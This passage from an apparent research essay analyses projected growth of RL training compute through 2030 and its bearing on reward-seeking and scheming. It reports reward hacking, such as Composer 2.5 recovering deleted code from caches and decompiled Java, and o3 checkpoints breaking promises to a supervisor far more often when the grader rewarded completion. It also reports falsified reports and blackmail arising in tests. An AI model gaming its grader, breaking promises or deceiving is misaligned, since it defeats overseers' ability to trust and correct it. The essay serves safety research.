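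Further growth therefore depends on revenue. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They point out that if that revenue tripled every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. Revenue doesn't have to grow as fast as computing power, because chips get cheaper, but a $2.6 trillion compute bill would still be about 25 times the two companies' annualized revenue in August.

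In an early sign of strain, Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The increase came partly from expensive short-term compute, which Anthropic expects to replace with cheaper long-term capacity.

#### Power and chips

Electricity may be harder to obtain than money. At threefold growth, each company would need as much power in 2030 as roughly 100 million average American homes use. At fourfold growth, each would need about as much as the United States uses now. Parekh reports that developers or local opponents had already delayed, withdrawn or blocked at least 47 large American data center projects by October 2026, and that the research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the planned pipeline credible.

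Chip supply can grow quickly for short periods. Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But for worldwide chip supply to grow even 2.5-fold a year, investment must keep rising steeply. Epoch AI suggests that investment in AI chips and data centers will be about $1 trillion in 2027. Growth of 70–90% a year from there would bring it to $5–7 trillion in 2030, or about 4–6% of today's world output.

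If investment instead stayed flat after 2027, computing power would keep growing for a while, because companies would add better chips to the ones they already had. Suppose the world's stock grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and each later year's investment buys 30% more computing power than the last. The stock at the end of 2030 would then be about ten times as large as at the end of 2026, before subtracting chips that wear out. Unless the leading developers took a larger part of the world's supply, RL compute would grow about tenfold if its share of their compute stayed constant, or at most 20-fold if it started equal to pretraining compute.

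#### A larger fraction of the fleet for one model

The projection could also be far too low. It assumes that the fraction of a company's compute that goes into one model stays constant, and that fraction is only about 1% for a typical Claude model. If a developer raised it to 10%, RL compute would grow ten times as much as projected.

There is little sign of such a rise so far. Amodei put the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, and Anthropic probably spent about $2 billion on compute in 2024, if its spending followed the fourfold trend. The model's share of that spending would be 1–3%, slightly more than for most of the 2026 models. The comparison is rough, but the cost of training a typical model seems to have grown no faster than the company's total compute spending.

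The largest models may be different. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run, which the company has delayed until at least January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At $225 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the run would cost $3.4 billion before any RL, or about 8% of the company's current annual compute spending.

Longer runs can also give one model more compute, but only until they reach the nine-month limit, which Epoch AI expects to happen between August 2025 and September 2029 (90% interval). After that, developers would have to use more chips at once, in bigger clusters or across several sites. Anthropic says it would probably allocate its compute differently if developers coordinated to slow the frontier, which could reduce the share going to new models.

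RL compute could grow 10,000-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 only if several of these factors combined. Suppose a company's total compute triples every year, and it starts by using 1% of its compute on one model. If RL already takes half of that model's training compute, the model's share of the company's compute would have to rise to about 60%. If RL takes only a tenth, a share of 12% would be enough.

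## How much outcome-based optimization pressure would that be?

RL compute could grow 40- to 250-fold by the end of 2030, but optimization pressure might not grow by the same factor. Optimization pressure is how strongly training pushes a model towards whatever earns reward. It has no standard unit, and compute is only a rough proxy for it. Developers can use extra compute for more attempts, longer attempts or a larger model, and only more attempts give the model more grades to learn from.

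### A hundredfold increase can bring three times as many grades

The number of graded episodes in an RL run is roughly its compute divided by the product of tokens per episode and FLOP per token. Suppose a developer uses 100 times as much RL compute, makes each episode 10 times as long and trains a model with three times as many active parameters. The model generates about 33 times as many tokens, but the number of graded episodes rises only by a factor of 100 / (10 × 3), or about 3.3. If the developer also puts 10 times as many episodes in each batch, the number of updates falls to about a third of what it was.

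Episodes have already become much longer. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that they were more than 10,000 tokens long when developers trained the first reasoning models. He guesses that tasks at the edge of o3's ability, which take a person about an hour and a half, require 1 million output tokens. He also cites METR's finding that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every seven months.

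If episodes lengthened at that rate from the end of 2026, they would be about 116 times as long four years later. With 40 to 250 times as much RL compute, a model of the same size would get between a third and twice as many grades as today. A model three times as large would get fewer than today even with 250 times the compute. Mixing in short tasks would raise the number of grades, but it could easily stay flat while RL compute grows a hundredfold.

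### One RL run measured in five ways

The choice of measure matters even more when comparing RL with pretraining. DeepSeek published enough about R1-Zero to compare its RL phase with the pretraining of its base model, DeepSeek-V3, in several units. The number of pretraining updates is an estimate based on typical batches of 10 to 100 million tokens.

| Measure | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
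|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 2.7 million GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 4% |
| Weight updates | 150,000 to 1.5 million | 10,400 | 0.7–7% |
| FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.6–1.6 × 10²² | 0.2–0.5% |
| Tokens trained on | 14.8 trillion | 21–53 billion | 0.1–0.4% |
| Graded results | 14.8 trillion | 5.3 million | 0.00004% |

The last row counts each predicted token in pretraining and each episode in RL as one graded result. By that count, RL looks about 100,000 times smaller relative to pretraining than it does in chip time.

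Every row is an incomplete measure of optimization pressure. Updates vary in size, and developers usually take smaller steps in RL than in pretraining. A single grade also adjusts the probability of every token in the attempt, so it affects more of the model's behavior than you might expect from one number.

A more direct approach would be to measure how far RL moves a model from its base. One way is to compare the probabilities that the two versions give to the same attempts. Suppose RL did nothing except make a model always produce the successful attempts that it used to produce a fraction $p$ of the time. Each successful attempt would become $1/p$ times as likely, and the distance between the two versions would be

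$$D = \log_2 \frac{1}{p} \text{ bits per episode}$$

The distance is 2 bits if the model used to succeed a quarter of the time, and 6 bits if it used to succeed once in 64 attempts. A small shift in a model's outputs can therefore take it from rarely succeeding to always succeeding, and can likewise make an unwanted behavior that the base model shows occasionally appear every time.

Distance can also be measured in parameters, but a short distance doesn't imply a small change in behavior. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that experts at many different tasks lie densely packed around a pretrained model's parameters. Its training method, RandOpt, tries random changes to those parameters, keeps the ones that help, and combines the predictions of the resulting models. If random guessing can find an expert nearby, RL could plausibly find a quite different character nearby too, though this extrapolates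 from skills to motives.

### Would RL need 99.9% of training?

A LessWrong commenter used the count of graded results to argue that pretraining still shapes models much more than RL does. Pretraining provides one result per token, while the commenter guessed that a typical RL task takes about 1,000 tokens to produce one. If a FLOP buys about as many tokens in either stage, the two stages provide equal numbers of results when

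$$\frac{s}{1000} = 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the RL share. The solution is 99.9%. At parity, by this count, RL would provide only about a thousandth as many results as pretraining. With episodes of 10,000 tokens, the required share rises to 99.99%.

The commenter called this one anchor among several and thought it overestimates the share RL would need. They concluded, more modestly, that pretraining will shape models more than compute comparisons suggest.

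Ord's essay makes a similar comparison in bits of information. He estimates that late in pretraining, each new token gives the model about 3 bits that it could not already predict. A pass-or-fail grade provides at most 1 bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, it provides about 0.5 bits, because success is more predictable. Ord calls these figures ceilings, since a model may not learn everything available. Partial credit could provide somewhat more than 1 bit, and a grade on a task is more useful than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

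Small amounts of RL have changed models a great deal, which is hard to reconcile with taking either count literally. The RL phase of Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 46,080 graded attempts. At 1 bit per attempt for whether the answer was correct, that is less than 6 kilobytes, yet the model's AIME score rose by more than 10%. R1-Zero learned to reason at length from at most 5.3 million such bits, or less than a megabyte. Another commenter pointed out that models from different companies have noticeably different personalities, and that their coding skills go well beyond what imitating the pretraining text would produce.

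The likely reason is that RL mostly works with abilities and concepts the model already learned in pretraining. Pretraining data includes descriptions of honest employees, people who cheat on tests, and programs that score other programs. Making one of those patterns more common in the model's behavior takes far less information than learning them all from scratch. Pretraining may therefore supply nearly everything a model knows, while RL still strongly affects which of its possible characters appears.

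That weakens the 99.9% figure as a guide to scheming. The figure may fairly estimate where a model's knowledge comes from, but if the base model can already represent both what users want and what the grader rewards, it could take very little information to shift its behavior from one to the other.

RL also isn't the only part of post-training that can cause such a shift. Engels and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind found that fine-tuning on examples causes many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced two odd behaviors largely to the model that had written the examples: confusion about dates and blackmail in a highly contrived test. For small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviors, but dropping the prompts did not.

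If RL gives a teacher model an unwanted trait, a student trained on the teacher's examples may inherit it with no RL of its own. A model's own RL compute may therefore understate how much outcome-based training shaped it. This may be true of DeepSeek-V3.2, which learned partly from specialist models.

### Outcome rewards and local feedback in Composer 2.5

RL compute also overstates outcome-based pressure when part of the training signal doesn't depend on the outcome. For example, Cursor described both the exploits that outcome rewards encouraged in Composer 2.5 and a second signal it added.

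Some of the model's synthetic tasks began with a working program and its tests. An agent deleted a feature while keeping the rest of the program functional, and the model then had to write the feature again. It earned its reward if the tests passed. As the model improved, it found ways to recover the deleted code instead of working out the solution, as Cursor reports:

- In one task, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out the file format and recovered the signature of a deleted function.
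- In another, it found compiled Java code and decompiled it to reconstruct a third-party programming interface.

Both took skill, and they show that a task can become flawed as models improve, since a weaker model would have left the cache alone and written the code. Cursor found these cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents, and says that large-scale RL requires increasing care.

The second signal addresses a different weakness of outcome rewards. An episode in this training can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid tool calls, the mistake hardly affects the final score. Cursor therefore gives the model feedback at the exact point of the mistake:

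1. Cursor inserts a short hint into the text just before the faulty step, such as a reminder of which tools are available.
2. The model, now reading the hint, gives different probabilities to what it might write next. The wrong tool becomes less likely and a valid one more likely.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that step only.

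Cursor used this method for behaviors ranging from coding style to communication, alongside the usual reward for the whole episode. The local signal depends on what the model did at one step, whether or not the episode succeeded. It provides much more information than a single grade because it compares probabilities for many possible tokens.

Two runs with equal RL compute can thus differ a lot in how much of the learning depends on outcomes. Cursor gives no figure for the balance between local feedback and outcome rewards in Composer 2.5. Local feedback also doesn't make a run safe, since the exploits appeared in a model trained with it. A hint can correct only a mistake that someone has thought to look for, so a novel exploit still earns the full outcome reward.

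### Grader-following rose during o3's RL run

The most direct evidence that more RL can produce reward-seeking comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). Apollo Research and OpenAI tested four checkpoints (saved versions) from one RL run of o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary tests because a model optimizing for the user's benefit and one optimizing for the grader's approval behave identically when the grader rewards helping the user. Asking the model is also unreliable, and a capable model that is told what the grader prefers may recognize this as a test. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs.

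They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate them. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

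$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

$R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. In each case, the other party's preference is the opposite of the grader's. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap near zero. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's.

The features were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. The researchers fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

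On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints against users, leadership and the law. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If the increase came only from later checkpoints learning the documents better, or recalling them more often because they reasoned for longer, those gaps should have widened too. The increase was clear on short Python problems and a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on ordinary programming exercises and coding tasks with a moral dilemma.

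The researchers then applied the same method to honesty. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and leadership that demanded honesty, and others described the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
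|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. Its honesty in the other condition depended heavily on believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

The researchers checked the method on versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please one known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four test sets it measured a slight lean towards the grader in the model trained to please users. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, so the trend across checkpoints is more trustworthy than the size of any one gap.

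The kind of RL mattered as well as the amount. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained models to cheat on tests for reward. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for Redwood's version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, training to cheat raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

None of this shows scheming, because these tests can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, but only the second would be scheming.

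The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project during a training course, so the method may have been at fault. Olmo may also have had too little RL or situational awareness for the effect to appear. If the effect requires a minimum level of either, small open models would be poor substitutes for frontier models in this research.

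### Varied training could favor reward-seeking

More varied RL environments might encourage reward-seeking even if total RL compute stayed the same. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that more varied training at the same compute favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

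A simplified version of the mathematics shows how selection can spread a trait that nobody rewards directly. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a model's attempts have some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its average reward. After one round, the fraction changes by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)}{\bar{r}}$$

where $r_1$ is the average reward with the trait, $r_0$ the average without it and $\bar{r}$ the overall average. If half of all attempts have the trait and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time, the fraction rises from 50% to about 54.5%. The scorer never needs to look for the trait.

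This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to RL. In a toy experiment, reward depended only on an action's quality, but actions also had a separate trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. If no action had the trait initially, it could not spread, because $p$ was zero. In the simplified version above, the trait also stops spreading once every attempt has it, so its growth must eventually level off even if RL compute keeps rising.

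The variety of environments matters because most tricks work in only a few of them. Suppose a run has 1 million episodes spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in one environment can earn reward in 100,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, the same trick is useful in only 1,000 episodes. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 1 million episodes either way, so its advantage over a trick that works in one environment grows 100-fold with no additional compute.

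*Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that was rarer at the start could still dominate after training if the RL was diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the diversity required by a roughly constant factor.

But variety may not always produce one general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes three possible results of mixing training objectives. A model might become a generalist, learn separate policies for situations it can tell apart, or keep switching strategies as the training changes. The result depends partly on how easily the model can distinguish the environments. A model that can always tell a web-shopping task from a bug fix has less need for a strategy that covers both.

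Variety is also hard to measure. Cursor's 25-fold increase in synthetic tasks did not necessarily make them 25 times as varied, since thousands of similar bug fixes may require fewer strategies than a few dozen different jobs. A useful measure would account for how well a strategy learned in one environment earns reward in the others.

### What a slowdown would mean for scheming risk

How slower RL growth affects risk depends on which of these quantities drives the risk. The table shows how much each would change in the four years after parity if RL compute grew by a factor of 2.5 to 4 a year and remained a constant share of training. The row for RL share instead shows how much that share could still increase at most.

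| What the risk might follow | Change over four years |
|---|---|
| RL share | At most 2× |
| RL compute | 39–256× |
| Graded episodes, if each becomes 116 times as long | 0.3–2.2× |
| Variety of environments or length of tasks | Not determined by compute |

#### If risk follows the RL share

On this view, pretraining gives a model fairly human dispositions and RL gradually overrides them, so the risk depends on the balance between the two. The risk would then level off soon after RL compute matches pretraining compute, because RL's share of training compute can at most double from 50%. Most of the increase would have come while that share rose from about 1% to half. A developer could reduce the risk by running the same RL on a larger base model.

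There is little evidence for this. Kaplan's warning about small base models with very intensive RL rests on a similar idea, but his evidence doesn't isolate the RL share. The Phi and DeepSeek results count against a simple version of the hypothesis, since RL changed both models a lot with less than 1% as many FLOP as pretraining. But it mainly changed their mathematical skill, and deeper motives might be harder to change.

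If the balance that matters is in graded results rather than compute, compute parity has no special significance. At parity, RL would provide perhaps a thousandth of the graded results, and that share could still rise a lot, or fall if episodes keep getting longer.

#### If risk follows absolute RL compute

In this case the risk keeps rising after parity, because RL compute keeps growing. Suppose a developer trains one model a year and its RL compute grows fourfold each time. Five successive runs use 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 units, so the fifth uses about three times as much as the first four combined. With 2.5-fold annual growth, that ratio approaches 1.5 over successive runs. Even after a slowdown, most of the RL ever done on a developer's models would be recent, and experience with earlier models would come from much smaller runs.

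How fast the risk rises also depends on how it scales with RL compute. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount of risk, a slowdown from tenfold growth every four months to fourfold growth a year makes the risk grow one fifth as fast. If scheming instead appears above some threshold of RL compute, a slowdown only delays when a developer reaches it.

The o3 experiment is the best evidence for this hypothesis, since the model followed the grader more after more RL. But the experiment covers only one run, in which RL compute, RL share, graded episodes and updates all rise together, so it can't show which of them matters. The checkpoints also can't show whether the trend continues at 10 or 100 times the compute.

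#### If risk follows variety or task length

Compute growth is a poor guide to the risk here. A developer can train on more varied tasks without using more RL compute, or use ten times as much compute on more attempts at the old tasks. Slower compute growth might even lead to more variety, because better and more diverse tasks become a more attractive way to improve a model once another tenfold increase in compute becomes expensive.

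A clear mechanism, the framework's predictions, and one toy model support the case for variety. Nobody has yet shown the effect in a frontier model by varying the number of environments while holding compute fixed.

There is even less evidence on the effect of task length. Longer tasks have more steps that the final grade doesn't directly judge, and they give a model more time to find shortcuts or gain access to things it wasn't meant to have. They also provide fewer grades for the same compute, which could reduce the pressure. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) lists RL on longer tasks and growing situational awareness among the trends whose effects the group wants to study.

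Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is training or testing it, and it could raise the risk under any of these hypotheses. A model can't try to satisfy a grader it doesn't know about. Højmark and colleagues expect more aware models to discover reward-seeking more readily with the same amount of RL. Awareness may well improve with pretraining too, in which case a slowdown in RL would not stop awareness from improving.

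### Slower growth gives researchers more time

Even if RL compute drives the risk and keeps rising, a slowdown could still help, because findings about one generation of models would be a much better guide to the next. The study of o3's RL checkpoints came out 15 months after OpenAI released the model. At tenfold growth every four months, RL compute would have increased about 5,600-fold in that time, and the results would have described a scale far below what developers were using by then. At fourfold growth a year, it would have increased less than sixfold.

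Developers would also increase RL compute by less from one model to the next. If grader-following rises gradually with RL compute, researchers are more likely to notice a worrying trend across several fourfold increases than across a single thousandfold one. They could try a remedy on one model and see whether it still worked on its successor before compute grew another tenfold.

The extra time helps less if something other than RL compute changes quickly. A developer might double the length of its tasks and add hundreds of new environments in a year when RL compute grew only fourfold. It could also exceed the compute trend by giving one model a much larger share of its chips.

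Researchers also need access to models during training. Apollo could compare early and late versions of o3 because it worked with OpenAI. vigji used Olmo, whose developer publishes its checkpoints, but did not find the effect seen in o3.
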